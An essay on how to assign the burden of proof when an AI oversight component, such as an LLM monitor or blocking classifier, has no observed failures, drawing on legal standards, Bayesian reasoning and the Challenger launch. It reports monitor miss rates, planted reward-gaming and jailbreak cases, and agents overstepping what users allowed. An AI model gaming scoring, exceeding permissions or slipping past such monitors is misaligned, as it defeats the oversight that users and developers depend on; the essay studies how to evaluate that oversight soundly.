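# Who bears the burden of proof when an AI oversight component has no observed failures

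## Oversight components and the claim that none has failed

An oversight component is a part of an AI system or its surroundings that is meant to detect, block or score bad behaviour by an AI model. Developers of large language models usually run several at once. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of any single one does limited damage. The protection this gives depends on how often each safeguard fails, and often the main argument for trusting a safeguard is that nobody has seen it fail. People disagree about how strong that argument is and who has to provide a better one.

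Three kinds of component come up often in the dispute. The first is the monitor, which checks the work of an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. The monitor is usually another language model. It reads the original request and a transcript of what the agent did, then judges whether the agent misbehaved. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors, sometimes asking for only a verdict and sometimes also for a supporting quotation from the transcript. They planted misbehaviour ranging from blatant cases, such as complying with a harmful request, to answers that game a task's scoring without doing the task.

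A classifier that blocks outputs stops an answer before it reaches the user. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own refusals. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations sampled from ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The production version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts a first check that uses little compute in front of a group of classifiers that uses more. Monitors and blockers overlap, since a monitor that reads a transcript while the agent is still working can also stop the next action.

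Developers use reward models earlier, during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Lambert (2025) describes the usual recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model on questions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

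The reward model turns each answer into a single number, *r*. In the standard version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. Only the difference counts, so the scale has no built-in point below which an answer is bad. That makes the reward model a slightly odd member of the family: it ranks, where a monitor or a blocking classifier says yes or no. Lambert also warns that training can over-optimise the score, because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective" for what people actually want.

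### Misses, false alarms and other ways of keeping score

A miss is a case of bad behaviour that the component should have caught and did not. A false alarm is acceptable behaviour that the component flags as bad. (Statisticians say false negative and false positive.) Yang and colleagues express both as rates:

miss rate = misses / (misses + violations caught)

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + acceptable cases let through)

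The miss rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor fails to flag, so calculating it requires knowing how many bad cases there were. Yang and colleagues assembled 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a harmless response to the same task, so they knew in advance which responses a monitor should flag. Real traffic isn't labelled this way. For a reward model, the nearest thing to a miss is scoring a bad answer above an acceptable one. Unlike a monitor's miss, this error makes the bad answer more likely in future when the score is used in training.

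Misses and false alarms tend to trade off against each other, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both. Claude Code is a coding agent that, when the figures were published, by default asked its user before it ran commands or changed files. Auto mode hands most of those approvals to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks calls first, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5% of calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff, and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

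Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. Anthropic says there are so few because each one requires the model to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

A miss becomes an observed failure only once somebody has recognised it as a failure and recorded it, which does not always happen. A failure-free record is a period of testing or use with no observed failure, so failures may still have occurred during it.

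Developers customarily evaluate a machine learning classifier without waiting for it to fail in use. They split their labelled examples in two, train on one part and hold back the other. The whole field depends on this method, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct judgments on the part held back. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the accuracy of current methods on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, at about 99.87%, high enough that researchers regard the problem as solved. This figure combines both kinds of error and describes the examples in the collection, so how much it shows about other examples is a separate question.

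Engineers in aviation and nuclear power work with a more demanding document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write one before major decisions such as a release, and that someone independent review it. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to overcome it. Held-out accuracy includes no such assumption, so readers decide for themselves what figure it has to beat.

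### A monitor with a clean record

In an invented example, a developer uses a monitor to check its AI agents' work, and the monitor has read 10 million transcripts. Over the same period, people discovered forty violations of the developer's rules in other ways, such as when an engineer noticed damage or a user complained. Staff checked and found that the monitor had flagged all forty, so it has no known misses. Because of this record, the developer wants to stop requiring a person's approval for some of its agents' actions.

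So far the developer has only run the monitor. If it granted wider permissions, it would be relying on the monitor, meaning that it would be taking a risk it would not take without the monitor. Hardly anyone would object to leaving the monitor on, so the dispute is about whether to grant the wider permissions.

Anthropic took a step of this sort in August 2026, when it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several of its plans would start with the classifier in place of the user's approval. It based the decision on tests rather than a clean record. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic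 attacks into real coding transcripts. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though the company warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Anthropic can say roughly how often its classifier fails on several sets of hard cases because it looked for failures and found them. The hypothetical developer has no failures to report, which may mean that its component works better or that nobody has looked as hard.

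### Two opening positions

One position is that the monitor's record is good and that anyone who doubts the monitor should point to a fault. It has been used heavily, and it has worked every time someone could check it against a known violation. Critics can't reasonably demand proof that it will never fail, because no software could meet that standard, and no amount of testing would satisfy a critic who can always imagine one more undetected miss. Pointing to a specific fault is more useful because engineers can fix it.

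Insisting on more evidence before adopting an automated monitor could also mean keeping a worse safeguard in the meantime, if the monitor would replace a person clicking through prompts, as it often would. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about AI law. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* objects that precautionary rules treat new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect statements from politicians, investors and academics who want solid evidence of risk before governments commit to far-reaching regulation. As Casper and colleagues point out, this is a varied group whose members often disagree with one another, and it is not unusual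 to want evidence before acting.

The opposing position is that whoever wants to rely on the monitor must show that it works. The developer holds the transcripts, can run the tests and stands to gain from the decision. An outside critic may be unable to find faults even if there are many. A monitor also raises no alert when it misses a violation, so no failure is recorded unless the violation is discovered some other way.

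People who take this view can also point to systems that worked well before they failed. Casper and colleagues, who argue against setting the bar for regulation too high, recall that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more relevant case from AI. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

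Defenders of the record can admit that the monitor must sometimes miss something, and critics who want a demonstration can accept one that falls well short of proof. Borrowing from the debate about law is a little awkward, because people in that debate who ask for evidence before action are usually addressing a government that wants to impose a rule. With the monitor, the developer is proposing something new, so asking for evidence before action seems to favour the critics.

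### Four questions in place of one

Part of the trouble is that both positions conflate several questions. "The record is good" describes the evidence, but people come to use it as a reason to grant permissions. Those who ask the developer to "show that it works" can easily slip into claiming that the developer has no evidence at all. The disagreement involves at least four separate questions.

1. Is the record evidence that the monitor works? This turns on whether the record would have looked any different if the monitor were poor. If the violations that slip past the monitor are mostly ones that an engineer or a user would notice, a poor monitor should have produced some known misses by now. If they are mostly ones that nobody would notice, it might have produced exactly the same forty out of forty.

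2. How strong is the evidence? The developer will be tempted to quote the 10 million transcripts and a critic the forty violations. Both figures are correct and both describe the same record, but they suggest very different degrees of confidence. Someone has to say which of them bears on the miss rate, and how low a miss rate the record can support. A person can grant that the record counts for something and still think that it counts for little.

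3. What strength does this decision need? "Wider permissions" could mean letting agents reformat files in a project folder or letting them alter a live customer database. It matters, too, what the monitor would replace. Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off every check, and arguably a step backwards for users who review each action with care. The component and the number are the same in both cases, and the verdict differs.

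4. Who must supply what is missing? Suppose everyone agreed that the record falls short of what the decision needs, and by how much. Somebody would still have to plant test violations among the transcripts, or pay people to search a sample of them by hand, or open them to outsiders who can. Until somebody does, there also has to be a default: either the permissions stay as they are, or they widen anyway while the critics go on looking for a miss.

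## What a burden of proof is and what decides who carries it

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence doesn't settle the case, so lawyers have rules for those cases. They also have terms for several things that people tend to confuse when arguing about a monitor. Suppose a tenant falls on the stairs and sues the landlord, claiming that a step was loose and that the landlord knew.

The tenant must produce some evidence that the step was loose, such as a photograph, before the judge will let a jury consider the question. This duty is called the burden of production. It can fall on either side as the trial goes on. For example, a landlord who blames the tenant's drinking must produce some evidence of drinking.

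The party who bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence does not reach the required standard. The tenant bears the burden of proving that the step was loose throughout the trial. If the jurors have heard all the evidence and still cannot tell whether the step was loose, the landlord wins without having shown that it was sound.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), a paper on how far legal burdens apply to ordinary argument, lists the usual standards from weak to strong. A scintilla of evidence is a weak standard. The tenant needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a case more convincing than the landlord's. Some civil claims require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

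A presumption is what the court takes as true until someone shows otherwise. If the landlord denies ever getting a letter of complaint, and the tenant proves having posted one, many courts will presume that it arrived. The landlord then has to give some reason to think it did not. (Scholars cut the subject more finely than this: *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) defines five types of burden.)

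All four ideas apply to the invented developer whose monitor flagged all forty violations that people found by other means. Suppose a committee at the company decides whether agents may act without a person's approval. The burden of production determines who has to plant test violations or search transcripts by hand. The burden of persuasion determines what the committee does if the results leave it unsure whether the monitor is good enough. A standard of proof might be 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in a hundred planted violations. A presumption might be that last year's test results still hold for this year's version until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

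*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses at length an example with the same structure from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. One person wants an investor to put money into a property, and another opposes it. If the investor stays in doubt, he won't invest, so the person urging the investment carries what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. The opponent can win by saying nothing, but that is risky because he doesn't know how little it would take to convince the investor. A critic of the monitor who stays silent takes the same risk, because the committee may find forty out of forty convincing enough.

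The philosophy paper *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes an attitudinal burden, which is the requirement to have enough evidence for a view, from a dialectical burden, which is the requirement to supply that evidence to others. Everyone with a view has an attitudinal burden and can't pass it to someone else. A critic who asserts that the monitor misses a lot needs evidence for that, and even a critic who says only that the question is open needs grounds for thinking so. Having this burden doesn't mean the critic has to run the tests.

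### Four grounds for placing the burden

The most familiar rule is that whoever makes a claim should prove it. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) show in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* that limiting this rule to positive claims, as many people do, fails because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "the monitor catches serious violations" can be reworded as "no serious violation gets past the monitor", which means much the same thing. The burden also doesn't always follow the wording. Historians make a positive claim when they say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, yet the burden now lies on anyone who denies it.

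Another view is that the burden should fall on whoever wants to change the existing arrangement. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, compared the holder of an established position to a garrison in a fort, which may be safe as long as it stays inside. The related precautionary principle puts the burden on people who say that a suspect new policy is harmless.

A more practical ground for assigning the burden is how much work it takes to get the evidence. Aijaz and colleagues measure the weight of a dialectical burden by the work needed to provide the support, and it makes sense to give the burden to whoever can meet it with the least work. Some demands are practically impossible to meet. Proving that no alien spacecraft ever visits the Earth would take a constant watch over the whole planet, and Pigliucci and Boudry dismiss the demand for such proof as a debating trick.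 Asking outsiders to find a miss without access to the transcripts is somewhat similar, though less absurd.

Finally, the burden can depend on which mistake would be worse. Pigliucci and Boudry call this a prudential burden, as opposed to an evidential one, which depends only on how plausible the claims are. A smoke alarm should be sensitive enough that burnt toast sometimes sets it off, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fire. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person seems much worse.

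These grounds mostly agree while the developer is still asking for permission. They come apart if the monitor has already taken over.

| Ground | The developer asks to drop human approval | Human approval ended six months ago and a critic wants it back |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | Developer | Both: one claims the monitor is good enough, the other that it isn't |
| Who wants a change | Developer | Critic |
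| Who can get evidence most cheaply | Developer, who holds the transcripts | Developer, who holds the transcripts |
| Which error costs more | Developer, if a missed violation would do far more harm than a delay | Developer, on the same condition |

Only the second row reverses completely, even though nothing about the monitor has changed. A developer that expects to lose the argument therefore has a reason to act first and argue afterwards. Six months of use may add some evidence, and going back to human approval has its own drawbacks. Both can be weighed directly, and the fact that the monitor is already in use adds little to them.

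Some of the remaining conflict disappears once each ground is matched to the burden it supports. Easy access to transcripts is a good reason to make the developer search them, which is a burden of production, but it isn't a reason for the developer to lose if the search is inconclusive. The consequences of errors are relevant to who should lose in that case, because they bear on what to do under doubt and how much doubt to tolerate.

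### How much doubt the costs allow

The cost of errors is also the only one of the four grounds that yields a number. Let *p* be the probability that the oversight component is inadequate for the proposed use. Relying on it gains an amount B if it is sound and loses an amount L if it is inadequate. The expected gain from relying is then

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Not relying gains nothing and loses nothing, so relying is the better bet only when this expression is above zero. That requires (1 − p) × B to exceed p × L, and rearranging gives

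p < B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the developer should rely on the monitor only if it is about 99.9% sure that the monitor is adequate. If B and L are equal, the threshold is one half, roughly the civil standard of preponderance of the evidence. By the same formula, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in eleven.

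The legal scholar Louis Kaplow applies this way of thinking to the law in *Burden of Proof*, where he looks for an optimal evidence threshold. He compares courts with doctors, who decide on treatment by weighing how likely the illness is, how much the treatment would help someone who has it and how much it would harm someone who doesn't. They don't use a fixed ratio of acceptable mistakes.

In the rule, *p* is the probability that the monitor falls short of what a particular job needs. This differs from the monitor's miss rate, because the same miss rate can be low enough for one job and too high for another.

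B and L also depend on what the monitor would replace. Suppose someone estimates L at 1,000 by assuming that a person would have stopped every dangerous action. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people approving commands stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the developer's staff did no better, even a monitor that caught nothing would add 136 to the expected loss, and the threshold would rise from about 0.1% to 0.7%. The evidence would still have to be strong, but it could leave about seven times as much doubt.

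The rule needs agreed values for B and L, which often don't exist. A critic who puts L at 10,000 gets a threshold of about 0.01%, while a developer who puts it at 100 gets about 1%. If both think there is a 0.5% chance that the monitor is inadequate, they reach opposite decisions despite agreeing entirely about the evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry find a similar disagreement behind Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations in the 1950s. McCarthy argued that a person might be a communist because nothing in the files disproved it. They think the accusation was wrong, but not because of its logical form. A biologist who assumes that a new species uses DNA, because nothing suggests otherwise, uses the same form of argument. The important questions in McCarthy's case were how large the communist threat was and how much harm a false accusation did.

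Losses that fall on other people cause a different problem. Suppose a failure would cause total losses of 1,000, of which the developer would bear only 10 and users and bystanders the rest. Counting only its own losses, the developer would accept a 9% chance that its monitor is inadequate. The acceptable chance drops to 0.1% only if the developer counts everyone's losses, which the rule does not force it to do. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer set the standard, or at least check the figures.

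The rule also allows only two choices, although a developer usually has more. The developer could widen permissions for harmless tasks first, or spend a month planting violations to test the component and then decide. Testing first delays the benefit, but the delay may be well worth it if the results could change the decision.

### Where the starting probability comes from

Pigliucci and Boudry try to make the evidential side of the burden equally exact with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds it says

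odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. On this account the burden lies on whoever defends the claim with the lower starting probability, and its weight is the amount of evidence needed to overcome that. It moves during an argument. If the two claims start level and one side can show that the other's hypothesis predicts some observation, the other side has to produce the observation or explain why nobody should expect it. How this works when the observation is a failure that nobody has seen is the subject of the next section.

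Combined with the cost threshold, the account gives a rough measure of how much evidence the developer must provide. Suppose the committee starts with a 10% probability that the monitor is inadequate, and the threshold is about 0.1%. The odds of inadequacy must fall from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 1,000, so the evidence has to be about 111 times as probable if the monitor is adequate as if it is not. A committee that starts at 50% needs a ratio of about 1,000. The starting probability therefore changes the required ratio ninefold, and it could easily become the main point of dispute between the two sides.

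Pigliucci and Boudry would take starting probabilities from the consensus of the relevant experts. A believer in flying saucers may sincerely start from a high probability of alien visits, but they don't think this puts any burden on astronomers. Relying on consensus works well enough for flying saucers, where a large scientific community has a settled view. For a new monitor there may be no consensus, and the people who know most about it probably work for the company that built it. In a footnote, Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that where experts have no view, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes the new or interesting claim. That would put it on the developer, but it brings back the question of which claim counts as new.

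Pigliucci and Boudry also take up a distinction that is easier to use, between global and local burdens, drawn by Henry Prakken and his research group. The global burden concerns what a side ultimately wants to establish, and it does not change during the argument. Local burdens concern the steps along the way and can shift with every exchange. Suppose a critic says that the forty known violations were easy to catch because they were all of the kind that users notice. The critic should then give some support for that charge. If the critic can't, that objection fails, but the developer still has to show that the monitor is good enough.

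### The objection that burdens are only rhetoric

Some writers, such as Weissman in *Epistemological Peeves*, would rather drop the idea of a burden of proof because it "can be verbally manipulated to favor any side". People could presume a new chlorinated chemical safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, or dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. He thinks arguing over which to presume distracts from weighing the evidence and the costs. He makes the same complaint about the null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test accepts unless the data strongly contradict it. In the search for the Higgs boson, which established physics predicted, "there is no new particle in this range" would have sounded like a modest default, even though it meant that the whole structure of particle physics was wrong.

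Both sides can use the same trick when they argue about the monitor. "Nobody has shown that it fails" and "nobody has shown that it works" can both be true of the same forty violations, and each sounds like a reason for the speaker's side to win. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* summarises the views of the legal scholar Richard Gaskins, who thought that much public argument had sunk to claiming to be right because the other side cannot prove otherwise.

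Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford make this worry more precise in their 2007 work on the burden of proof in argumentation, where they argue that theorists borrowed the idea from the courts too hastily. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold for the evidence to meet. Many discussions aim only to make a claim more or less credible, so people can adjust their confidence with each piece of evidence, and it need not matter whether their belief passes a particular point. Hahn and Oaksford also use this distinction to rethink fallacies, such as the argument from ignorance, that other theorists explain by a misplaced burden of proof.

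This seems right about a large part of the dispute over monitors. Researchers trying to estimate a miss rate don't need a presumption in anyone's favour, and would probably do worse with one. Aijaz and colleagues consider a similar sceptical argument, that each person should simply match belief to the available evidence. They largely accept it where the burden is to have evidence and the only aim is to find the truth. But they defend uneven burdens of supplying evidence, because a discussion in which everybody had to defend everything would never get anywhere. For example, someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't have to argue for it, but someone who denies it does.

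Weissman concedes that very unequal costs justify asking for stronger evidence on one side, which is what the threshold expresses. One person with settled values for *p*, B and L doesn't need the concept of a burden, because the rule already gives an answer. A group can't always rely on the rule alone, because its members may disagree about all three numbers and still have to act. If a committee adjourns without agreeing on whether agents need a person's approval, one policy or the other will still be in effect the next morning.

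Ronald Allen made this point about courts in his reply to Gaskins. Litigation has to end in a decision under uncertainty, and with a burden of proof everyone knows how it will end if the uncertainty remains. He added that courts state their standards of proof to both sides in advance. Much of the answer to Weissman depends on this advance notice, because a rule is hard to manipulate when a committee writes it down before seeing the results. A rule that somebody proposes halfway through the meeting may be exactly the verbal trick Weissman describes.

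### The night before the Challenger launch

A burden of proof can also change sides without anyone proposing it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers, mostly from Marshall Space Flight Center. The shuttle Challenger was due to launch the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments against hot gas, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

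The report of the presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, quotes the participants at length. When asked to quantify the danger, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones.

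Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later they came back, said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board.

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. Boisjoly testified that on this occasion the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual position. Lund likewise said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and told the Presidential Commission that he should have noticed the roles switching but had not.

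In legal terms, the burden of persuasion had moved and the standard had risen. The contractor normally had to show readiness, so inconclusive data would have been a reason not to fly, but with the burden reversed they became a reason to go ahead. The burden of production had also moved, since the engineers now had to supply numbers on the effect of cold. Boisjoly said that he and a colleague had been trying to get some of those numbers since October.

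Not everyone remembered the evening as a reversal. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those on other launch questions, and Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Both could be sincere, because Lund's account can be true even if nobody gave an order. Mulloy's remark about new criteria also shows how hard it is to use the status quo to assign the burden of proof. He took the status quo to be the existing launch rules, which the engineers wanted to change, while the engineers took it to be the range of temperatures at which shuttles had flown, which NASA wanted to go outside.

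Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, saw why the engineers could never have met their burden. He asked Boisjoly whether he had been trying to find proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman replied that he couldn't have found it, because "five of them didn't". The boosters had six such joints between them and only one failed, so the cold did not make failure certain. The engineers could truthfully say only that it made failure more likely. That would have been a strong reason to wait if Thiokol had still needed to show readiness, but it fell short of the proof that the meeting seemed to require.

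It also mattered who judged the argument. In Wigmore's example, the investor hears both sides and has no stake in either. At the teleconference, Marshall's managers argued against the engineers and also judged whether the engineers had made their case. According to the Presidential Commission, the senior officials responsible for the launch never learned of the objections, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. The Commission also reports that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call. A company has an arrangement similar to Marshall's if its monitor team decides for itself whether the monitor is good enough.

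NASA's 24 flights looked failure-free only if failure meant losing a shuttle. Hot gas had damaged an O-ring on the second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that one primary ring had never sealed and that the backup ring behind it had eroded too. The Presidential Commission records that Marshall responded with a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Managers had already begun to speak of "allowable" erosion, a term the Commission traces to September 1984.

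The flight history contained the evidence about cold that the engineers needed. That night, managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63 degrees or below, compared with three of twenty at 66 degrees or above. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison. Whoever carries the burden of production has a reason to look for such evidence, and before the burden was reversed, that would have been the people who wanted to fly.

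In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman objected to treating the earlier flights as proof of safety, and compared it to taking comfort in having survived the first shot at Russian roulette. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. These estimates were for shuttle flights in general and didn't account for the cold, but they lead to very different decisions under the cost rule. At 1 in 100, a launch is worth the risk only if losing the shuttle and its crew would be less than 99 times as bad as the launch is good. At 1 in 100,000, the loss could be almost 100,000 times as bad. People also disagreed about the benefit of launching that morning. Thiokol had at first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, while Mulloy feared that a 53-degree rule might hold up launches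 until April. With so little agreement on the numbers, the decision depended heavily on whether the shuttle would launch if nobody could prove it safe or unsafe.

The engineers at least had damaged rings as evidence, because NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after most flights, which let them take apart and inspect the joints. When a monitor misses a violation, there is no comparable evidence unless someone goes back through the transcripts.

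## When the absence of failures is evidence

To argue from ignorance is to treat a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it. Logic textbooks list this as a fallacy, often with the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The argument that a monitor works because nobody has seen it miss anything seems to have the same form. But so does the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found side effects, and scientists often draw conclusions of that kind.

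Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the form of arguments from ignorance is sound enough and that the textbook examples are weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, illustrate the difference between weak and strong examples with a drug that showed no toxic effects in tests. It is reasonable to conclude that the drug is not toxic if a toxic drug would have produced toxic effects in those tests. The strength of this conclusion depends on the test's sensitivity (the chance that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic), its selectivity (the chance that it shows none if the drug is harmless) and how likely toxicity seemed beforehand.

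Suppose the drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a selectivity of 95%. A toxic effect in the test raises the probability that the drug is toxic from 50% to 93%. A clean test raises the probability that it is harmless from 50% to 76%, which is weaker but still useful evidence. The ghost argument is much weaker because nobody has a test that would detect ghosts and ghosts seemed unlikely in the first place.

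Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether people judge arguments this way. Participants read invented dialogues, some about a drug's side effects, in which one character tried to convince another. The researchers varied whether the evidence was a positive finding or the lack of one, whether it came from one test or fifty, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. All three affected participants' judgments in the direction the theory predicts.

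The drug example makes the number of tests hard to ignore, so Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, varied the source of the evidence instead. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and arguments from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, so the source mattered far more than whether the argument was positive or negative. These ratings show what people find persuasive, which isn't always what ought to persuade them, so the case for the account rests mainly on the probability theory.

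Some philosophers say the ghost fallacy is a fallacy because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the weakness without explaining it. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe something, so a critic has to explain why it isn't one in the ghost case. Likewise, a critic of the monitor would do better to explain why a bad monitor could have had the same record than to accuse the developer of shifting the burden.

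### How much a clean result is worth

Bayes' theorem turns that explanation into a number. For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is

likelihood ratio = P(clean result if the component is sound) / P(clean result if it is defective)

Suppose a sound component always passes a test, and the test reveals a defect, if there is one, with probability *s*. A clean result is then 1 / (1 − *s*) times as likely from a sound component as from a defective one. If the component has a 20% chance of being defective before the test, the odds of a defect are 1 to 4. A clean result from a test that reveals 90% of defects divides those odds by 10, which lowers the probability of a defect to about 2.4%. If the test reveals only 5% of defects, a clean result leaves the probability at about 19%.

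| Share of defects the test reveals | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of a defect afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 19% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

The committee in the earlier example needed a ratio of about 111. A single test could provide that only if it would expose about 99.1% of inadequate monitors.

Many weak tests can together provide strong evidence. Forty-five clean results from tests that each catch 5% of defects are about as strong as one clean result from a test that catches 90%, provided each test has an independent chance of finding the defect. If none of the tests cover the place where the defect lies, running forty-five of them is no better than running one.

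Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same reasoning against the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear has visited. It isn't evidence if nobody went outside to look, or if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, because the snow would then look the same either way. Stephens adds that the argument shows only which way a belief should move, and that how far it should move depends on the probabilities. Similarly, the lack of observed failures in the monitor is evidence only to the extent that people have looked in places where a failure would show.

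### Severity

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sets much the same requirement without using prior probabilities. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give a less favourable result if the claim were false. In the example above, the severity of a clean result is the share of defects the test would reveal, which is 90% in one case and 5% in the other.

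The two accounts can disagree when the prior is strong. Suppose a monitor comes from a team with an excellent history, so the committee puts the chance of a defect at 1%. The monitor passes the test that reveals 5% of defects, and the chance falls to 0.95%. A Bayesian can reasonably say that the monitor is about 99% likely to be sound. Mayo would say that its soundness has hardly been tested, and nearly all the committee's confidence does come from the team's history.

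Bayesians and Mayo also disagree about whether a tester's rule for stopping affects the evidence. *Beautiful Probability*, an essay in defence of Bayesian reasoning, discusses two medical researchers who each treated 100 patients and cured 70, but had different rules for when to stop. Under traditional statistics, one result can be significant and the other not. A Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both because the data are the same. Suppose one developer decides in advance to plant 100 violations, while another keeps planting them until the monitor's score looks good and happens to stop at 100. Both monitors catch 97. Mayo would count the second result as less severe, because a mediocre monitor could have reached a good score by luck at some point. Neither Mayo nor a Bayesian would excuse a developer who left out the runs that went badly.

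A committee can use both the cost rule and severity. The cost rule needs a probability that the monitor is inadequate, which severity doesn't provide. But people who will never agree on a prior can often agree on whether a test would have found a particular fault. Severity also depends on the fault. A test made up of blatant rule-breaking may be a severe test of whether the monitor catches blatant violations but show almost nothing about whether it catches subtle ones.

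### From a violation to a recorded failure

In daily use there is no single test. A miss is recorded only if every event in a series happens, so the miss goes unrecorded if any one of them doesn't.

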